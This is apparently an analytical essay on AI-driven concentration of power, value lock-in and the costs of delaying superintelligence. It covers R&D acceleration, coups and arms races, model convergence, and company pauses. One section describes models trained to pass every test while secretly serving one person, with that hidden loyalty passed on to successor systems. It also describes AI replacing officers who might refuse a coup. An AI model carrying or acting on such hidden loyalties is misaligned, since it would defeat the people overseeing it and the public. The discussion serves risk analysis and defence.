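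The figure is less certain than this interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training hardware doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year. These findings count against Millidge's expectation of diminishing returns, at least in the short run.

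Outsiders can't check all of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. If it is right about the value of that information, some of its lead consists of secrets that rivals can't easily copy, as someone worried about a runaway leader would expect.

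In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, which makes it easy to miss from outside. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

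METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested whether a better model makes its users faster researchers. In this small pilot, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used only one task, and AI helps most on tasks like this one, where results are easy to measure. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are hard to check.

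The balance of power depends most on who gets the speed-up. Suppose capability doubled every three months before the speed-up and one company starts six months ahead, so the gap is 4-fold. If only the leader doubles its pace, it makes two years' worth of progress in the next year while its rival makes one. Its lead grows to 18 months of work at the old pace, and the gap grows to 64-fold. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 4-fold, and the rival needs only three months to reach the leader's current level.

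The second case currently looks closer to the truth. Rivals can rent many of the models that speed up research, and OpenAI also reports rapid gains. Its agents finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But nobody has measured several companies in the same way. If one company kept the best research tools to itself for even a year, the second case might no longer hold.

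### Power inside a country

Power within each state could pass to very few people even if companies and states stayed evenly matched. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could bring this about by replacing the soldiers, officials and police who might refuse to join a coup.

Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each of whom would independently go along with it 90% of the time. The chance that all 20 do is about 12%. If copies of one AI system hold all 20 posts and the system has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 go along is 90%. Real officers influence one another, so the actual difference is smaller, but if the AI system fails to refuse, all 20 copies still go along.

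One danger is AI systems that are openly loyal to an individual. A head of state might require AI systems in the military and civil service to follow the leader's instructions, even illegal ones. Each step could look like an ordinary efficiency reform, and by the time the courts objected, the chain of command would have nobody left who could refuse an order.

A company's head, a senior engineer or a foreign spy could also train a model to behave normally in every test but secretly serve whoever they chose when it mattered. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, this hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until systems that shared it were running much of the army. The person responsible would need far fewer accomplices than a traditional plotter, and no official would have to know.

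The third danger is exclusive access. If a small group can use a much more capable system before anyone else, it could plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than the institutions that are supposed to check that group, even if the AI isn't disloyal. The leaders of an AI company are in this position while they keep a model internal, and so are any officials who get it first.

Competition between companies gives only partial protection. A rival can offer the public a comparable model, which shortens any period of exclusive access. But companies also compete to give large customers what they want, including a government that wants obedient AI soldiers. If three companies each supply a third of an army and all accept the same terms, the president has as much control over the army as if one company had supplied all of it. The American government's export controls in June 2026 showed that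 it can pressure a leading developer without a new law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that several independent bodies share access to the most capable systems. Giving a legislature or a court AI as good as the executive's is much safer than giving it to everyone, and it does more to balance power than another company having it would. But some of the people who have to adopt these rules are the people the rules are meant to restrain.

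This weakens the case for relying on the number of competitors. The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power, so a faction that captured its government would control most of the supply, even if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had competed fiercely until then. Matolcsi could be right about a dominant power even if Millidge is right that no developer can outrun the others.

### Which measurements would settle it

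The most useful measurement would compare the leading companies' internal models on the same private tests, dating each model from when the company first had it rather than from its release. Dividing the lead in months by the doubling time would show which row and column of the first table the world is in. If the result stayed below one, no company would be even twice as capable as its closest rival. If it rose towards six, Matolcsi's forecast would look much stronger. Based on public figures, the result is now probably below one, since the leaders seem to be two or three months apart.

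METR could repeat its Anthropic study at OpenAI, Google and a Chinese developer to compare how much AI speeds up research at each. If the speed-up is similar everywhere, self-improvement alone won't widen the gaps between them. If it is much greater for whoever has the best unreleased model, even a small lead will tend to grow. The comparison requires only the overall speed-up, which Anthropic's redactions suggest companies would let an outside body publish more readily than the details.

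Attack time is harder to measure because the only complete test would be a real attack. Security researchers could still measure how long AI systems take to break into copies of well-defended data centres and how long defenders take to find and fix the same flaws. If the defenders consistently finished first, a lead of several months would be much less dangerous.

Checking whether power stays spread out within a country requires different tests. Some auditors could train models with hidden loyalties and count how many of them other auditors detect. Legislators could ask how many people would have to agree before the most capable AI systems, or the chips that run them, served a single faction. If that number falls while the leading companies' models remain about equally capable, power is concentrating in a way that model rankings won't show.

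## Whether a world of many powers can lock in too

Global value lock-in could happen without a single ruler, even if several states and companies stay roughly equal in power for as long as anyone can foresee. There are at least four ways it could happen. Competition could reward the same behaviour everywhere, strong defences could freeze each power's initial share, AI systems could enforce a treaty that nobody can change, or everyone could come to rely on similar AI models.

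### Competition that nobody controls

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses a small economic model to explain how competing firms can reach an outcome none of them wanted. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the wage, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Suppose each replacement saves the firm $100, but the lost sales reduce profits across the industry by $150. A monopolist would bear the full $150, so it would keep the worker. One of ten equal firms would bear only $15 of the loss it caused, so all ten would replace a worker, and each would end up $50 worse off.

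The model therefore predicts that the problem is worst in fragmented industries. The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect. But it explains why adding competitors can make a bad outcome harder to avoid.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps even more because these systems can't run without people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and a government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has good reason to educate them and avoid angering them. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did everyone's work, every government could be in that position.

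A world of many powers can lock in without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may hand military decisions to AI because it fears a rival that already has. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but it also leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

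Having many independent states offers little protection against lock-in, because they all face the same pressures. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests how lock-in might begin. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even if their work reflects human values less well.

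Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this would leave every human powerless. People would still own the capital, so the income AI earned would go to them, or at least to the minority who owned a lot of it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to stop. He therefore expects power to concentrate among a few humans. He guesses that if developers can align AI, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

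To make the strongest case he can for the scenario he doubts, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models, and several geopolitical blocs. This is a problem for anyone who wants to spread power, because the more parties there are, the less likely they are to all keep a promise to hold back. If each has an independent 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 81% with four parties but only 36% with 20.

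Defenders of the hypothesis reply that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. The British government still does many things in the king's name, though he has little say in them. But Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. A better reply is that culture shapes what people want. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, rich consumers aren't an independent check on those systems.

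*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted AI progress. Davidson also thinks a slow problem would give people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable if the people losing influence still have enough of it to act when they notice. Even if Davidson is right about who ends up in charge, most people would have far fewer options, though the number of states might not have changed.

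### Whether AI frees values from competition

Competition has always helped decide which values survive, since people who value hard work tend to gain more resources than people who live for pleasure. Some writers expect advanced AI to end this, because a pleasure-loving AI system that plans far enough ahead will see that it has to work hard now to enjoy itself later. It will behave just as an ambitious system would until it is safe, then spend what it has gained on pleasure. AI systems would then compete equally well whatever their values, and each set of values would keep roughly the share of power it started with.

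The opposing argument is that such patience slows growth. The pleasure-loving system must ensure that all its copies and successors will still love pleasure when the time comes. A system that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip most of that checking and take more risks with new designs. Suppose the two systems start with equal resources, and the careful system's grow by 9% a year while the careless one's grow by 10%. The careless system has about 2.5 times as much after a century and nearly 100 times as much after five centuries.

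A system that ignores what its successors value will soon have none that resemble it. Competition would probably favour systems that pass on their values with a moderate degree of faithfulness. The best degree would be lower where resources were unclaimed, as in untouched solar systems, and higher where everything already had an owner. People who expect competition to continue note that today's most powerful societies aren't the ones that try hardest to control what their members believe, although China is at least a partial exception.

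The dispute depends largely on how much checking slows growth. If restarting original copies of an AGI works as well as Finnveden and colleagues hope, the careful system might grow by 9.99% a year instead of 9%, and the careless one would be only about 5% ahead after five centuries. Research that makes AI systems faithful to their makers is valuable for other reasons, but it would also make the initial distribution of power matter much more.

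People may lose options they would choose to keep, whether or not competition keeps shaping values. If it stops, a faction with 5% of the world's power may keep that share permanently, and a moral view that no powerful actor held at the start may never gain influence. If it continues, the values that spread will be those that help their holders multiply, as Karnofsky feared.

People could still influence a future shaped by competition, because competitors mostly have to adapt to one another, and many different arrangements among them can be stable. Living things still carry traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. Traits of the first AI systems might likewise persist in their successors, but nobody could count on a particular value surviving.

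### An arms race as a lock-in

*Are competing nation states already in lock in* suggests that competition between states may already have locked the world into an arms race that can never end, and asks whether that is worse than a world government. In this "multilateral lock-in", no state can safely stop competing unless the others do, so the rivalry outlasts every government that takes part. Pessimists add that a process selecting for strength will produce bad societies unless there is a specific reason to expect good ones.

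A critic of this idea argues that rivalries tend not to last. European countries fought one another for centuries, and most of them now cooperate in the European Union. It is fairly clear how a world dictator could use surveillance to stay in power forever, but much less clear what would make a rivalry permanent. Selection can also favour good societies, because countries compete partly by getting rich and attracting migrants, and both usually benefit existing residents.

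The critic is right about the past. A rivalry that could still end in peace, conquest or merger isn't locked in. But AI might lock in a world of many powers, either by making conquest impossible or by making agreements unbreakable.

### Borders that nobody can move

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill notes that past periods of defence-dominance were temporary, because castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found a way past them. If defence still had the advantage at technological maturity, no new weapon would overturn it. Weak states could then survive beside strong ones indefinitely, and each would keep roughly what it had when the advantage set in.

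Star systems are the extreme case, if they are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks they might be. People could begin claiming them soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. He estimates that the sun puts out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

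The rule for dividing up the stars would therefore matter enormously. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups at the time would own almost everything. An auction would favour the richest. A committee could devise a fairer scheme, but its mistakes might last just as long. Suppose three blocs end up with 60%, 30% and 10% of the stars. They could still trade, but the third bloc would have little to offer, so the final shares would depend heavily on the initial ones.

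Values might still change inside each bloc. If people in three blocs with secure borders could argue, vote and leave, the blocs might try different ways of life for billions of years, which is close to what a defender of pluralism wants. But if each bloc used AGI to make its constitution permanent, nobody outside could rescue the people living under the worst one, so each bloc's own institutions would have to keep it open to change.

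### Treaties that nobody can break

Rivals could also end their competition by agreement. MacAskill describes how two countries might bind themselves indefinitely by treaty. Each would build all its military and police AI systems to obey the treaty, and would inspect the other's systems closely enough to confirm their goals. Such inspection would require a far better understanding of AI systems' inner workings than anyone has today.

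If an unbreakable treaty became possible, both countries would have a strong motive to sign it. Suppose they are quarrelling over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each on average, while splitting the prize equally is worth 50. If one side instead has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and the other side expects 10. The stronger side will therefore refuse any deal that gives it less than half, and may well get much more. The treaty would preserve that advantage long after the balance of strength had changed.

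Adding more powers can make a bad treaty harder to change. If a sensible amendment needs every party's consent, and each party independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, it passes 64% of the time with two parties but only 11% of the time with ten. A world of many powers could therefore stay stuck with a rule that a single government would have repealed. MacAskill doesn't think such treaties have to be permanent, and an expiry date or majority voting would help.

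### How chance can pick one winner

Many independent choices can produce a single outcome without an agreement. *Competing Technologies* (Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2010) simulates and extends a model of two competing technologies, A and B, that the economist Brian Arthur devised in the 1980s. Buyers arrive in random order. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but all of them also benefit from owning what other people own. Arthur's example was the video recorder. As more people bought VHS machines, shops stocked more VHS tapes.

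In the simulation, each buyer values their preferred technology at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 0.01 to its value. A buyer who prefers B will therefore buy A once A's lead exceeds (0.8 − 0.2)/0.01, or 60 buyers. The table shows one possible sequence of purchases.

| Buyers of A so far | Buyers of B so far | Value of A to someone who prefers B | Value of B to the same person | What that person buys |
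|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 0.75 | 1.25 | B |
| 520 | 480 | 5.40 | 5.60 | B |
| 1,031 | 970 | 10.51 | 10.50 | A |
| 1,940 | 970 | 19.60 | 10.50 | A |

At first, people buy the technology they prefer, so the lead changes at random. Once A is 61 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B buy A, and every further sale widens the gap. A wins only because slightly more of the people who prefer it happened to arrive early. If A and B are each preferred by half of buyers, one technology gets that far ahead after an average of 3,721 (61²) buyers. An early lead of 30 buyers raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 75%.

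Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar then tried to break the lock-in. Once A had two-thirds of the market, they made B's own appeal ten times as great for everyone and A's a tenth as great. This never worked. In the last row of the table, someone who prefers B would value B at 17.7 after the change, but A at about 19.4. They had to change the values a hundredfold before buyers went back to B.

Countries choosing AI models, chips or legal templates could get stuck in the same way, even with different tastes and no common ruler. But the model assumes that the ten-thousandth user adds as much value as the first. If the benefit of matching other people levelled off below 0.6, nobody would abandon their preferred technology, and both would survive.

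### How rivals survive or come back

Both technologies can also stay in use if buyers overlook small leads or won't switch for small gains. In one version of the simulation, buyers didn't notice a lead smaller than 5% of the market and followed their own taste instead. Nine of ten runs then avoided lock-in, because after 10,000 sales a random lead is typically about 100 buyers, far short of the 500 that people would notice. Lock-in also became rare when buyers switched only for a gain of at least 5%.

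After lock-in, competition tended to return if the people who preferred B stopped benefiting from other people's choices. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar conclude that anyone who wants to reopen a market should try to reduce the rewards of conformity before building a better product. With AI, that might mean making it easy to move data and tools from one company's models to another's.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, add a third force, such as political decisions, to the market and the technology itself. When only two forces act, they can reinforce each other and hold society in a single stable state. A third force can create an unstable state next to it, from which society could fall back or move into a wider lock-in. A government can therefore help break a lock-in, but the equations are too abstract to predict which of these will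 follow.

Continued innovation can also unseat a leader. In *Innovation and Lock-in*, Cantner and Vannuccini (2016) combine a process that favours whichever technology is ahead with improvements that bring diminishing returns, and find that one technology's dominance is sometimes reversible. Forecasters have also predicted lock-ins that never happened. Spulber (2008) recalls that the European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its rivals, and was badly wrong.

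These are good reasons to doubt that an early lead in AI products will last, and the lead has repeatedly passed from one model to another. The same reasons are less reassuring about the very long run, because at technological maturity a laggard could no longer hope to catch up through a breakthrough.

### Different models, similar answers

People who choose different AI models may still get much the same advice. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Identical texts score 1 on this measure, and randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

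Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in rival countries, scored 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone" when asked to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of training data or train on text that other models wrote. They also found that automated judges' ratings of answers match people's ratings less closely when people disagree with each other, which could lead developers to train minority tastes out of their models.

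Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) show in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that such scores are hard to interpret. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But neither team collected human answers for comparison, and people might give similar answers too.

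Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river. Other images included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver, though many of the rarer ones appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the models are capable of more variety than they usually show.

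Models' default answers probably matter more for lock-in, since most users won't ask for an unusual one. If officials in ten countries each asked a different model to draft an AI law, and the drafts were as alike as the metaphors, about eight would start from the same idea. But metaphors and mottos are very different from laws, and officials have colleagues, voters and opponents who will object to a draft they don't like. The experiments are a reason to check whether models also converge on political and moral questions, but they don't show that governments are converging.

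### Feedback between people and models

Similar advice would be more dangerous if it reinforced itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes how this might happen. People tell a chatbot what they think, its developer trains the next version on what they said, and the new version repeats their opinions to them. They become more confident because they take this as independent confirmation, even though some of it came from them. The developer then trains the next version on these more confident opinions.

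Qiu and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis, first tested it on 100 simulated people played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted a supposed expert that knew only what they believed. On all four topics, a range of opinions narrowed to a cluster near one extreme. One topic was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring. Opinion began in two camps, and after 200 rounds almost everyone agreed. Real people can check facts and talk to one another, but the simulated people had no other source of advice and saw no new evidence, so it isn't surprising that they converged.

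Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. If the feedback is real, the variety of ideas in people's own messages should start to fall faster whenever a model version trained on newer data replaces an older one. On their main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, this happened at all three replacements they could study. But over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for other changes, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant.

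This is weak evidence for lock-in. People may have written about a narrower range of subjects because they had learned what the chatbot was good at, without changing their opinions. The data also cover only one company's models. Several companies that learned from separate groups of users might interrupt the feedback, unless they also trained on one another's output. Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters the chatbot answers that some people see. To test for lock-in, researchers would have to continue the experiment through several generations of models and measure what people believed as well as what they typed. They would also have to check whether those people could still change their minds when they saw good evidence against their views.

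## What it costs to delay irreversible decisions

Experiments like that take years, and people may have to make irreversible choices about AI before the results come in. On all four views, people should delay something, whether superintelligence, a final constitution or strict rules. Economists have a way to work out when such a delay is worthwhile.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed why irreversible choices need special treatment. A country that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back if it later learns that the valley was precious, but if it leaves the valley alone and learns that nothing there mattered, it can still build the dam. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value,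 because the country can use whatever it learns. The OECD explains that quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to put its army permanently under AI command. Doing so is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and declining is worth 0, so both choices have an expected value of 0. But suppose the government can also wait, which loses 10 in value but gives it a 60% chance of finding out which outcome it would get. If it finds out, it goes ahead only in the good case, and this policy is worth 50 on average. If it doesn't, both choices still have an expected value of 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20.

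Waiting can be best even when going ahead looks like a good bet. If the good outcome has a 60% chance, going ahead now is worth 20, but waiting is worth 34 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 − 10). The government should go ahead now only if it is more than 83% sure of the good outcome.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the value of learning while waiting from the net value of waiting. In this second case, the learning is worth 24 and waiting costs 10, so the net gain over going ahead is 14. If waiting cost 30, the learning would still be worth 24, but the government should go ahead.

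The government might also lose its choice while it waits, because a rival overtakes it or an accident settles the matter. In the original example, if this happens with probability *r* and the forced outcome is worth −50, waiting is worth

30(1 − *r*) − 50*r* − 10,

which reaches zero at *r* = 0.25. If the forced outcome were worth −100, waiting would stop being worthwhile at about 15%. The table gives the break-even risk for other cases, with the forced outcome at −50.

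| Chance that waiting reveals the answer | Waiting costs 0 | Waiting costs 10 | Waiting costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0% | Never worth waiting |
| 40% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| 60% | 38% | 25% | 13% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

People who disagree about delaying AI mostly disagree about how quickly they would learn, how much would be lost by waiting, and how likely someone else is to decide for them.

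The example simplifies in two ways. AI development isn't all or nothing, and *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some of the theory's results change when people can choose how much to develop. People may also learn mainly by going ahead, as Millidge argues they did with GPT-4. A pause that kept researchers from studying more capable models might slow the learning that was supposed to justify it.

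### Lives lost while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers have used, because the patient will also die without the operation.

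He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40. By this test, people should accept a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, they should accept a risk of up to 33%.

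The 97% figure matters less than it seems to, because it compares launching now with never launching, and many people who want a delay don't want a permanent one. The calculation also leaves out how the extra years are distributed. Almost everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97% of people tomorrow so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, but doing so would be just as acceptable under this calculation.

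Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research is steadily reducing the risk. His answer is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow progress, because waiting hardly reduces the risk.

In a 2021 model by Binder, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it would raise the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the chance of disaster during that year. If the risk from launching is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best length of delay depends on which disaster one is worried about.

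| Danger while waiting | Chance per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from natural causes only | 1 in a million | 94 years |
| Human extinction from all causes except AI, if the risk is this high | 0.1% | 29 years |
| Death of a person alive today, at the current world average | 0.75% | 10 years |
| Death of a person alive today, at a constant rate that leaves 40 years on average | 2.5% | 5 months |

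The last two rows differ because the risk of death rises steeply with age. If the risk were constant, an average of 40 remaining years would mean a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Bostrom's model uses a constant risk, so it probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Even someone who cares only about people alive today might therefore want to wait several years.

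The first two rows apply to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Bostrom leaves that point of view for later work, but he discussed it in a 2003 essay on "astronomical waste", the enormous number of possible lives lost while humanity delays settling space. He concluded that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for that loss.

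Slow learning widens the disagreement. If the risk fell by only a hundredth of its value each year, waiting a year would raise the chance of success from 80% to 80.2%. That proportional gain of 0.25% is less than the 0.75% of people who would die that year, so people alive today would do best to launch immediately. Someone worried only about a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would wait almost 80 years.

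### Other catastrophes and less careful rivals

A delay also exposes humanity for longer to dangers that superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered diseases. Bostrom expects these dangers to grow as other technologies improve. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then make survival more likely by shortening the dangerous period.

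Delay adds risk from other dangers, but this doesn't always outweigh the benefit. In the second row of the table, those dangers add up to a risk of almost 3% over 29 years, while the risk from AI falls from 20% to about 1%.

Careful developers also worry about who will get ahead of them if they stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, feels the harm of delay personally. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He nevertheless concluded that AI companies should slow down.

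A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explains why a company might want everyone to slow down but refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders see an 80% chance of a good outcome if they build the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. If a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, stopping first is worthwhile only if the others are at least 57% likely to follow.

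Buterin's objection to plan C applies here too, since every company can believe it is the careful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can set a good example, and that this encourages others to race. The 60% in the example may therefore result partly from the company's own decision to compete.

### Anthropic's six weeks

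In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They warned that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

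Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, which drew up Plan A, put these measures into its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout the period of rapid automation.

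| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Lifland suspects that the first figure is slightly too low, and the estimates for a 60–90 day wait are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These results are similar to the earlier ones, but they come from the same model, so they are not independent confirmation.

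Amodei hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". Each day of waiting produces about two days of delay, so even one extra year would require waiting about six months after every model.

### Why one company's pause buys so little time

Anthropic postponed only the pretraining of one model, and its other research continued. Its staff could still improve existing models with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. They could also look for better training methods, so a model started in January would be better than one started in November. Six weeks without pretraining therefore delayed progress by much less than six weeks.

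A waiting period has a similar weakness, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models will be needed after AI starts rapidly improving itself. Even if all research stopped for 14 days after each one, the total delay would be only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing to do is stop. The comparison is fair about how little Anthropic would slow down, but it leaves out other AI developers.

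Those other drivers limit what any company can achieve alone. As with MacAskill's one-month pauses, stopping helps only until a rival catches up. If the leader is two months ahead and stops all its work for a year, the world gains only two months.

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if every American company stopped, the world would gain a year at most, unless China slowed down too. Amodei seems to think that much time would be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. They disagree more about how fast people can learn than about how long a pause by one country would last.

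An agreement may also be needed soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows progress.

Still, two or three days is a poor measure of what Anthropic's pause was worth, because the company got six weeks to improve its security, and a stolen model could wipe out its lead overnight. The pause also postponed AI's benefits by only a few days. Even if superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, that delay would mean at most about half a million more deaths, compared with seven million for a full six-week delay. Someone who accepted all of Bostrom's reasoning could therefore support the pause if the security work achieved something. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, and another reader of StanislavKrym's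 post wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs.

### A limit that companies share

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* applies these limits even to AI with the right goals, since people may be unable to control something they can't understand. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

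A shared limit could reduce the risk that a careful company falls behind, but companies need a common way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures to start the process, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

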